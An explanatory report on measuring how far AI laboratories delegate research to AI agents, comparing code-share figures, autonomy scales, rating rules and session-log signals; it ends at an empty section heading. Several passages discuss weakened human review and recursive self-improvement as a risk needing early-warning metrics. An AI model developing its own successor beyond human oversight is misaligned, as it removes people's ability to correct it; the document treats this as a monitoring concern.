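# Measuring how much AI research is delegated to AI, as distinct from assisted by it

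## What AI usage figures count, and what they leave out

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own models in the research that produces the next ones, and several publish figures on how much they do so. The best known figure is the share of new code that AI writes. OpenAI also reports how much it spends on agents and how long they run. These are usage metrics, which a company computes from records of how people and AI systems work, such as lines of code, sessions, tasks, or tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text). Most published usage metrics measure raw volume, counting all AI activity alike whatever part the human played. A line of code that a researcher accepts with a keystroke counts as much as one that an AI system wrote while working alone overnight.

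In assisted work, a human directs the steps and AI supplies parts of the result, while in delegated work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request. A laboratory could move most of its research from assistance to delegation while its published AI usage figures barely changed.

### One task, three ways of using AI

Suppose a researcher wants to add an evaluation to a training pipeline, the software that trains a model. The evaluation is a test, say two hundred math problems, given to the partly trained model at regular intervals so the team can track its progress. The job is to find the right place in the pipeline, write code that gives the model the problems, write code that scores the answers, and run everything to check that the scores make sense.

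With inline suggestions, the researcher chooses every step. She picks the file, decides which function comes next and types its first few characters. The code editor then shows the rest of the line in gray, and she accepts it or keeps typing. She checks each suggestion as she accepts it, and a colleague checks the whole change in code review before approving it or sending it back. The editor's logs hold a very detailed record of this use. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) could report that engineers accepted 37% of suggestions because Google logs each suggestion that stays on screen for more than 750 milliseconds. The commit, a saved set of changes that enters the project's history under an author's name, usually carries only the researcher's name.

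In chat-assisted coding, she describes the scoring function to a chatbot, gets forty lines back, pastes them into the editor, runs them, and pastes the error message back into the chat. The pieces of code are larger, but she still decides which piece to ask for and what to do with it, and she checks the result by reading and running it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dates this way of working to 2023–2025 in a timeline of its own practice in *When AI builds itself*. Chat-assisted coding leaves the poorest record of AI use, because the conversation is in one system and the paste is in another, and nothing ties the pasted lines to the model unless the company joins the two records.

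An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next without waiting for a person. Here the researcher writes one paragraph about the evaluation she wants. The agent reads the pipeline, picks where to add the evaluation, writes the code, starts a short training run, hits a crash and fixes it. It may start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job such as writing tests. Three hours later she finds a finished change, looks at the plot of scores, skims the code and approves the merge, which adds the change to the shared codebase. The agent chose nearly all of the steps and did most of the checking through its own tests. This time the work leaves a detailed record, with a log of every command, a count of tokens and hours, and commits that often name the agent as co-author. Outsiders can use such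 labels to count what agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub. The log does not show how carefully the researcher read the code before she approved it.

Real work falls at many points between these cases (Epoch AI, a research organization, distinguishes six levels of autonomy). But in all of them, the product is lines of code in a merged change, and a code share counts those lines.

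### How a company arrives at a code share

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, documents the simplest version of this measure for its customers. It is the number of committed lines that AI generated, divided by the total number of committed lines that AI generated or humans wrote. Calculating such a fraction requires deciding what unit to count, which text to credit to AI, and which code to include in the denominator. These choices can change the result substantially.

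Chandra and Tabachnyk give an unusually exact formula for the share of code completed by AI at Google. They divide the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and manually typed characters, leaving out pasted text. By that measure, AI completed 50% of code characters in June 2024. If an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from AI suggestions and pastes in 400 that a chatbot wrote, the formula also gives 50%. The share would be 30% if the pasted characters were counted as human text, and 70% if they were counted as AI text.

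Google has offered no comparable formula with its company-wide figures. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*). That is half the share Chandra and Tabachnyk had reported four months earlier, so the two numbers almost certainly rest on different definitions. On the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, Pichai described the 25% as checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and said the number was now well over 30%. "Involves" could mean that a change with one accepted suggestion counts in full, or that only the characters in that suggestion count.

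On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed about 50% of the company's code to coding agents, with engineers reviewing it afterwards. Two months later, Pichai (2026) reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall. News reports such as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* present 25%, 50% and 75% as a single rising series. They may be one, but Google's description of what it counts changed over that period from accepted suggestions to agents. Without a unit or a formula, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise reflects more AI-written code and how much reflects a change in counting. The figures also cover all new code at Google, and code for AI research is only a part of that.

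Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched as a research preview in February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic defines the figure as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It gives two reasons to think the figure is low: the attribution system has gaps, and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. The footnote gives no rule for counting a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then rewrote.

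The starting figure may also be too low. Before Claude Code, people at Anthropic were already pasting in code from chatbots, which is hard to attribute afterwards. If the attribution system depends on marks that Claude Code leaves, the rise from low single digits reflects both more AI use and better records of it. Anthropic does not explain the method in enough detail to determine whether this is the case.

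The 80% figure is often cited alongside an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code when scripts and experimental code are included. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses that estimate in its headline, though the article distinguishes the two figures. The difference matters here because much of the research happens in scripts and experimental code. The measured figure covers production code, so for the code closest to AI research, the public has an estimate by executives.

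### The same 80% at two different laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each merge 1,000 lines of code in a week, 800 of them written by AI. In the first, the AI's lines arrive as 200 inline suggestions of four lines each, so 200 times an engineer decides what should come next and looks at what she is accepting. In the second, an agent produces the 800 lines as two finished changes of 400 lines each, and an engineer writes two requests and gives two approvals. Both laboratories report that AI wrote 80% of their code. If the first laboratory switched to agents over the following year, it could keep reporting 80% throughout, and the figure would not show the change.

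Delegated work can also produce almost no code. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text for context. Claude tested one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to a single debugging flag, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The engineer clearly delegated the work, but a fix like this may add only one line to the codebase.

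Anthropic's evidence that it has moved toward the agent end comes from records other than the 80% figure. The rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks that were most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year earlier, although another instance of Claude judged the results. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months. A company could report the same 80% share without any of this being true.

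A code share also becomes less informative as AI gets involved in nearly all code. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that in October 2026 Pichai called Google's 75% figure "like meaningless", arguing that AI now deeply influences every part of the code the company touches. He has a point about the metric, though "influences" is even vaguer. If AI touches every change, the remaining question is how much of each change it carried out on its own.

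### Automation, acceleration and oversight

People tend to cite usage figures as evidence of one of three things, which are worth distinguishing because each can change without the others.

Research automation is the extent to which AI does the tasks of AI research in place of people. These tasks include writing code, choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in choosing goals. In one project from April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor baseline and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, working for 800 cumulative hours at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing.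 Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A count of merged lines of code would capture very little of what the agents or the humans did.

Research acceleration is the increase in the speed of AI progress that results from using AI in research. Output per person can overstate it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In the company's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-deferred cleanup, which is useful but may not speed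 up the development of the next model.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization, gives the overall speedup as 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster and s is how many times faster it got. If coding took half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If coding took no time, the factor would still be only 2. Because p is a share of time, a share of lines of code cannot be used in its place.

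Google has begun to cite results that are closer to measures of productivity. Pichai said that in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, code submissions rose 30% and rollbacks, in which engineers reverse an earlier change, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* points out that these figures are not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

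AI usage figures also don't show whether human oversight keeps up. Google's phrase "approved by engineers" covers both an engineer who spent an hour with the code and one who clicked a button. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and in a retrospective test the company found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, since those bugs had got past capable engineers, but the test concerned a consumer product, not research code. A laboratory with a review bottleneck can let the queue grow, which slows work, or let people read less closely, which weakens oversight, and the share of its code written by AI would look much the same either way.

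### Why a warning figure is in demand

Anthropic's main worry is recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could happen before most institutions have prepared. Opinions on the timing differ widely. Pichai says Google is "pretty far from the end state". Hindustan Times also cites a Gladstone AI report in which most of the researchers interviewed, including some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months.

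A government would want notice of increasing delegation while it still has time to write rules or negotiate with other countries. Public benchmarks can't provide this, because they measure what models can do, not how far a company relies on them to build the next ones. A laboratory also needs notice so that it can strengthen security and review before it hands over more of the work. Anthropic would also like developers to have the option of a coordinated pause, and it writes that a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The share of code written by AI would make a poor trigger, because Anthropic's rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about fifteen months and has less than 20 points left to rise, yet by the company's own account people were still choosing the goals.

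## Choosing a scale of autonomy

To measure how much research it delegates to AI, a laboratory has to rate each piece of work by what the AI did and what the person did. Researchers have proposed scales for this since the 1970s, first for machines and later for AI agents. The choice of scale affects the result, because the same hour with a chatbot can count as automation on one scale and rank at the lowest level of another.

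### Six levels, from unused to autonomous

The scale that fits AI research best comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. It runs from 0 to 5, and Anthropic has since used it to rate its own research. The levels are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose the loss in a training run, a number that measures the model's errors, jumps, and someone has to find the cause and fix the run. The middle column of the table below paraphrases Epoch AI, and the examples are invented.

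| Level | Meaning | Example: the loss jumps during a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing. | The researcher reads the logs and tests her theories by hand. |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, ideas or polishing text, but does not change how the work happens or who does it. | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means, then carries on as before. |
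| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. The human mostly drives and reviews everything. | AI writes a script that plots the loss for each data source. She chose the plot, checks the script and interprets the result. |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction. The human makes the calls and joins the pieces. | She names three possible causes. AI runs a test for each one, and she decides which cause is right and puts together the fix. |
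| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. The human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. | She asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent chooses and runs the tests. She steers it away from one dead end and approves the fix. |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. | A monitoring agent detects the jump at night, traces it to corrupted data and restarts the run from an earlier saved copy. Staff find out from the log. |

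Levels 1 to 3 are assisted work and levels 4 and 5 are delegated work, so a measure of delegation depends most on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

Denain, Kwon and Ho use Epoch AI's scale to rate kinds of task by how far current AI systems automate them, whereas a laboratory would use it to rate particular pieces of work that its staff and agents did. The wording suits both uses well enough, but a laboratory's rating depends on where the task begins and ends. For example, the chatbot that returned forty lines of scoring code did most of the task if the task was to write the scoring function, but only one chunk under close direction if it was to add an evaluation to the training pipeline.

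### The task list behind the scale

The post takes its name from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but it is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks, and the first, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

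Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled more than sixty narrower tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases of the research cycle. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists these phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The run phase, for example, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and making sure the systems that serve models to users stay stable. The jumping loss would fall under monitoring. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5.

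The task list splits a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Work that takes research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, is divided more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. Arranging the list by stage of model development was considered but rejected, because tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared in several stages.

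A laboratory can use the task list to find gaps in its records. It may have detailed logs of agents writing code but almost nothing on how its staff decide which experiments to run. If it rates only the tasks it logs, it may conclude that AI leads most of its research when AI only leads most of its coding. With the list, the undocumented tasks at least appear as empty rows. OpenAI has used the list in its own measurements.

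The authors call the ratings "quite subjective" and the list an initial attempt, and they invite corrections. The version on Epoch AI's newsletter site adds that the views are theirs and not necessarily the organization's. Subjectivity is a bigger problem for a laboratory rating its own work than for a newsletter, since a disagreement of one level can change whether work is classified as assisted or delegated.

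The list also describes how humans do research today. Researchers write memos to summarize their findings, but Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to if they have other ways to communicate. AI might also make progress by routes that look nothing like current research, which a list of human tasks would miss. If staff merely stopped writing memos, a task with a low rating would drop off the list and the automated share calculated from it would rise, although nobody had delegated anything new.

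### Scales that divide autonomy differently

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human makes and carries out every decision. At level 10 the computer acts on its own and tells the human only if it decides to. The levels in between differ mainly in what happens once the computer has picked an action. At level 4 it suggests the action, at level 5 it acts if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time, and at level 7 it acts and then has to report.

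This scale works well for one decision at a time, but an agent that adds an evaluation to a pipeline makes hundreds of decisions at different levels. It opens files and runs tests without asking (level 7 or higher), then waits for approval before the merge (level 5).

Sheridan later helped to split the scale by stage. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives separate ratings, from fully manual to fully automatic, for four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that reads every log from the night's training runs and ranks the anomalies, but leaves the response to staff, would score high on the first two stages and low on the others. A single number would put it somewhere in the middle, alongside systems that partly automate every stage. The four stages are harder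 to apply to an agent, which may go through all of them every few seconds. The model also has no separate stage for deciding what to work on, which is a large part of research.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrates them with an agent researching the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator directs the work while the agent suggests search queries or completes code. A collaborator edits a shared plan, takes some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential step. An observer can watch the agent or shut it off.

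Feng and colleagues distinguish the consultant level from the approver level by whether the agent has already made a decision when it asks the user a question. Before writing the final report, an agent at the consultant level might ask the user what she wants the report to look like, while an agent at the approver level picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

A laboratory would need to adapt their scale before using it to measure delegation. The scale describes how developers designed an agent to behave, which may differ from how people used it on a given day. The "user" can also be another AI system, so a subagent that consulted its parent agent at every step would get a low level even if no human was involved. A measure of how much research people hand over should count only human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internal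 agents by risk, nonetheless adopts all five levels as they stand.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), part of a series on what people do with Claude, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation includes directive use, where Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where users automate a task and give feedback as needed. Augmentation includes learning, iterating on a task with Claude, and asking for feedback on one's own work. In November 2025, 45% of sampled conversations on Claude.ai were automation and 52% were augmentation. About three-quarters of requests through the API, which lets other software call Claude, were automation.

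The same report, published in January 2026, added a separate rating from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making users delegate to Claude. In one of its examples, "Translate this paragraph into French" is automation because Claude does the whole job in one go, but it involves little autonomy because there is little to decide. Appel and colleagues found that API use was much more automated than use of Claude.ai, yet people on Claude.ai gave Claude more autonomy on average. Sampling may explain part of this, since they could analyze API requests only as isolated prompt-response pairs. Still, a laboratory's share of "automated" use would partly reflect how short its exchanges were.

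Level names and numbers mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places the scale by Feng and colleagues, which names levels after the user's role, beside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names them after the AI's role. On the Feng scale, a "consultant" is a user whose agent takes the lead, while on the Morris scale it is an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it.

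### What a single number hides

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) breaks autonomy down into the authority to carry out a task, to divide it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change the collaboration, for instance by bringing in other participants. It arranges these in five cumulative levels, AL0 to AL4 (different from Anthropic's AL0 to AL5). On this scale, an AI that can start tasks can always carry them out too, but research work often doesn't follow that order.

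Suppose a researcher specifies forty training runs with exact settings and one measure of success. An agent spends two days running them, restarts the ones that crash and returns a table of results. The agent has a lot of freedom in how it carries out the runs but no say in the goal. Now suppose an agent reads three months of results and proposes studying why a model performs badly on rare languages. The team agrees, and a researcher does all the experiments herself. The AI sets the goal in this case but does little else. A laboratory that rates only the experiments would put the training runs at 3 or 4 and the language study at 0 or 1.

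The language study may be the more important development. Anthropic still finds Claude weak at choosing goals, so a laboratory would want to know if its staff began to rely on AI for this. Epoch AI's list partly solves the problem, because a laboratory could rate the choice of project, in the decide phase, separately from the experiments, in the run phase. The laboratory would need records of how the project was chosen, which are much rarer than logs of code.

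To keep such differences visible, a rater can record four dimensions next to the level:

- who set the goal (a human, an AI system, or a human choosing among an AI system's proposals)
- who planned the steps
- how often a human intervened, meaning that someone corrected or redirected the agent while it worked
- who accepted the result (a human, an automated test, another AI system, or nobody)

How much is delegated to AI can differ greatly between planning and execution within one session. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions while Claude did roughly 80% of the execution. A rater would call much of that work delegated if they looked only at execution, but assisted if they looked only at planning.

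The number of interventions should be reported with the length of the task, since three corrections in ten minutes aren't comparable to three in ten hours. The number of agents should be reported separately from how autonomous each one is. Osmani argues that most single scales mix up how far one agent goes by itself with how many agents someone coordinates. A researcher who runs thirty agents and manually arranges every handoff between them produces a lot of activity, but she has delegated much less than the number of agents suggests.

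### Difficulty and ability

A task's difficulty doesn't determine how much autonomy it involves. An agent might rename a variable in 300 files without any help, which is level 5 work but not research. Another might have little autonomy while contributing one step to a difficult proof, because a researcher directs it line by line.

The Economic Index gives a large-scale example of tasks that differ in difficulty but not in autonomy. Appel and colleagues compared requests to develop and debug software with requests for help with everyday personal tasks. Claude estimated that a person would need 3.3 hours for the average software request and 1.8 hours for the average personal one. It judged itself successful in 61% of the software cases and 78% of the personal ones. The average autonomy rating was 3.5 out of 5 for both. If difficulty and autonomy were the same thing, the software requests should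 have had a noticeably different rating. All of these figures are Claude's own estimates, which the Economic Index describes as accurate in direction but not exact.

A rater should therefore assign the autonomy level without regard to the task's difficulty and record the difficulty separately, for example as the hours a skilled person would need.

Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They propose letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The least human involvement it needs to reach that success rate determines its level of autonomy. A laboratory can use such a test to find out what it could delegate, but not how much it actually delegates, because staff may supervise an agent closely on work it could have done alone,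 or leave it alone on work it can't do.

### The three ways of using AI on each scale

The table below rates the three ways of adding an evaluation to a training pipeline. Some of the ratings are debatable, especially on the older scales, which were not written with language models in mind.

| Scale | Inline suggestions | Chat-assisted coding | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 0–5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
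| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 5 (the editor inserts a line if she accepts it) | 4 (the chatbot suggests code and she does the rest) | 7 for most steps, 5 for the merge |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four stages | Medium for choosing an action, low for the rest | Medium for analysis and choosing an action, low for the rest | High for all four |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | 1 (operator) | 1 (operator) | 4 (approver) |
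| Appel and colleagues, type of use | No conversation to classify | Feedback loop (automation) or task iteration (augmentation) | Directive (automation) |
| Appel and colleagues, autonomy, 1–5 | No conversation to classify | Toward the low end | Toward the high end |

The 1978 scale ranks inline suggestions above the chatbot, because the editor inserts the text itself while the researcher has to paste the chatbot's code by hand. That difference is relevant when a computer controls a mechanical arm, but it is little help in judging who is doing the research. The scale by Feng and colleagues puts both at level 1, so a laboratory's level would not change if it moved from suggestions to chatbots. The chatbot session could fall on either side of the Economic Index's main divide, depending on whether a rater sees the pasted error messages as feedback on an automated task or as joint work.

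Epoch AI's scale puts the three in the expected order and places the boundary of delegated work between the agent and the other two. That makes it the best choice for a headline rating, provided the laboratory also records the four dimensions. Its weakness is that level 4 combines three conditions: the AI completes most of the task, the request is high-level, and the human mainly supervises. Raters will disagree when only some of these hold.

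### Two cases between levels 3 and 4

A researcher wants to compare two ways of filtering training data. She writes a two-page brief that specifies the filters, the model size, the five runs to start and the metric for comparing the results. An AI agent then works alone for six hours. When two runs exceed the available memory, it changes a setting and restarts them. She reads and accepts the results.

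This is level 3 because the researcher made four of the five decisions that could have changed the result, and the agent made only one, about the memory problem. There is a good argument for level 4, since the agent did nearly all the labor and worked for six hours without a human message. But the request was not high-level. The researcher directed the steps as closely as if she had sent them one message at a time, so the work was still assisted.

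In the other case, the score on a math evaluation falls by nine points overnight, and a researcher tells an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent starts by checking the data. She gives it access to a folder of logs and later tells it to stop using machines that another team has reserved. After an hour she tells the agent that the data is fine and asks it to look at how the software reads the model's answers. The agent devises a test, finds that the new model formats its answers differently, rewrites the code that reads them and runs the evaluation again. She approves the change.

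This task is level 4. The researcher corrected the agent's course, which level 4 allows, and the agent worked out what to do next. It decided what to check first and how, how to test her idea, what to change and how to confirm the fix. She made one decision of that kind, which may have been the most valuable. The level doesn't reflect that, but the record of interventions does. The record would list two interventions, the order to leave the reserved machines and the hint about the answers. Granting access to the logs doesn't count because it corrected nothing. If she had rewritten the code herself and asked the agent only to rerun the evaluation, the task would be level 3.

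### Rules for breaking ties

Two raters could apply the following rules independently to any task that seems to fall between levels 3 and 4.

1. Settle the unit before the level. The task is the outcome named in the first request, and later messages that pursue the same outcome belong to it.
2. Rate what happened, whatever the agent's abilities or permissions.
3. List the decisions that could have changed the result, such as the choice of method, test or fix. Give level 4 if the first request left the steps open and AI made more than half of these decisions. Otherwise give level 3.
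4. Leave out passwords, permissions, budgets and limits on which machines to use.
5. If the agent made a choice and asked for a yes or no, count the decision as the AI's. If it offered options or asked what the person wanted, count the decision as the human's.
6. After a correction, check who worked out the next steps. If the human dictated them or took over, count those decisions as hers.
7. Treat instructions from one agent to another as the AI's work.
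8. Ignore how difficult the task was, how long it took and whether it succeeded. Record these separately.
9. If the raters still disagree, give level 3 and mark the task as borderline.

The threshold of one half in rule 3 is an interpretation of "most" in Epoch AI's definition, and counting decisions takes judgment, so a laboratory should have both raters try the rules on the same sample of tasks before relying on them. Rule 9 also biases the figure downward, which could delay a warning. To show the size of this bias, the laboratory can calculate the delegated share with and without counting borderline tasks as delegated. If 90 of 200 tasks are clearly at level 4 or 5 and another 16 are borderline, the share is 45% without the borderline tasks and 53% with them.

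## Reading autonomy from session logs

To decide between levels 3 and 4, a rater needs to know what the researcher asked for, what the agent decided and when the researcher stepped in. Coding agents record much of this in session logs, which hold every message from the user and every tool call (a single action such as reading a file, editing it or running a command). A laboratory with thousands of sessions a day can't have people read them all, so it has to rely on signals that software can compute from the logs. These signals all have some connection to autonomy, but they can also change for unrelated reasons.

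### How long an agent works between messages

A turn is the stretch of agent activity between one human message and the next. Long turns, such as one lasting forty minutes, suggest delegation because nobody is directing the agent's steps by message during that time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the API. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, a duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then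 declined somewhat.

The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it came from users learning to trust the tool as well as from better models. It tentatively attributes the decline to the number of users doubling between January and mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. A laboratory's 99.9th percentile could likewise fall if it gave agents to a hundred new employees who used them for quick questions, even if everyone else was delegating more.

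Turns are also shorter when a faster model does the same job or when an agent splits it among subagents, and longer when the agent has to wait. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code records with GitHub data from the company's customers, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another agent only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. Jellyfish Research therefore counts the agent's active minutes separately from the total. A laboratory should do the same, because waiting is a bigger problem in AI research than in most software work. An agent may start a training run and then have nothing to do until the next morning.

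A turn's duration also doesn't show how large the task was. When the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need. In a 42-minute turn, an agent might do work that would take a person five hours, or work that would take ten minutes.

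### Actions per message

Another way to measure how much an agent does on its own is to count its tool calls per human message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each message led to around ten actions on average. In about 2% of sessions, the average was more than 100 actions per message.

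*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compared 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from the company's own staff, recorded in February and August 2025. The longest chain of tool calls without human input in each transcript grew from an average of 9.8 calls to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude also rated the later tasks as more complex, so a shift to simpler work doesn't explain the change.

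Counts of actions depend on what the tool treats as one action. An agent can rename a variable in 300 files with 300 edits or with one command. The counts also depend on how the user writes. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a message from a novice typically set off about five actions and a message from an expert about twelve. The classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, so more actions per message can reflect closer direction. The researcher who wrote a two-page brief for five training runs would score very high on this signal, but her task was still assisted work. After Anthropic controlled for factors such as the kind of work, its value and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% from the bottom of the scale to the top, far less than the raw difference between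 five and twelve.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. In the February study, experienced users did so more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

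Anthropic argues that users supervise differently as they gain experience. If they had simply stopped supervising, interruptions should have become rarer. Suppose an agent takes forty actions, and the twelfth is an edit to the wrong file. A new user is asked to approve each action and can refuse that edit, so she doesn't need to interrupt. She may also have stopped reading the requests by then and approve all forty. An experienced user turns the requests off, watches the edits and stops the agent at the twelfth. The new user's log contains forty approvals and the experienced user's log contains none, but the experienced user may have paid more attention.

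This account is plausible, but the evidence doesn't fully establish it. The figures for approvals and interruptions are separate averages, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. A log can't show whether someone was watching, so a researcher could have followed an automatically approved session with no interruptions closely or left it running overnight. Automatic approval is best treated as a permission, and the tie-breaking rules rate what happened regardless of the agent's permissions.

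Interruptions are closer to interventions, but many are not corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. In another 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Some tools can't separate these cases. For example, the records that Jellyfish Research used do not distinguish interrupting an agent from giving it more context.

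A count of interruptions also misses most corrections, because people often let the agent finish before correcting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report that something was broken. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten objections. The rate of objections was roughly the same when AI wrote over 99% of the committed code, so a very high share of AI-written code did not mean that users had become passive.

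An agent can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A laboratory that began to delegate harder work might therefore see more questions, which would look like a loss of autonomy. Under the tie-breaking rules, the user's answer counts as a human decision when Claude offers a choice between approaches, as it did in 35% of the cases where it stopped itself. The rules ignore requests for credentials or access, which accounted for another 12%.

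Anthropic also found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns. The two studies had different users and may also have defined clarification differently. Baumann and colleagues give a call to Claude Code's built-in question tool as their example, so they may not have counted questions that Claude asked in ordinary text. Laboratories would need to agree on what counts as a question before comparing these rates.

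Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had stopped noticing mistakes. But the average would fall too if people split the same work into more sessions. It is also unclear what counts as an intervention. Anthropic's earlier study gives an average of 4.1 human turns per transcript for August, fewer than the 5.4 interventions reported for the same month. The two studies must have counted different things or used different samples, so their figures can't be treated as a single series.

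### Who plans and who executes

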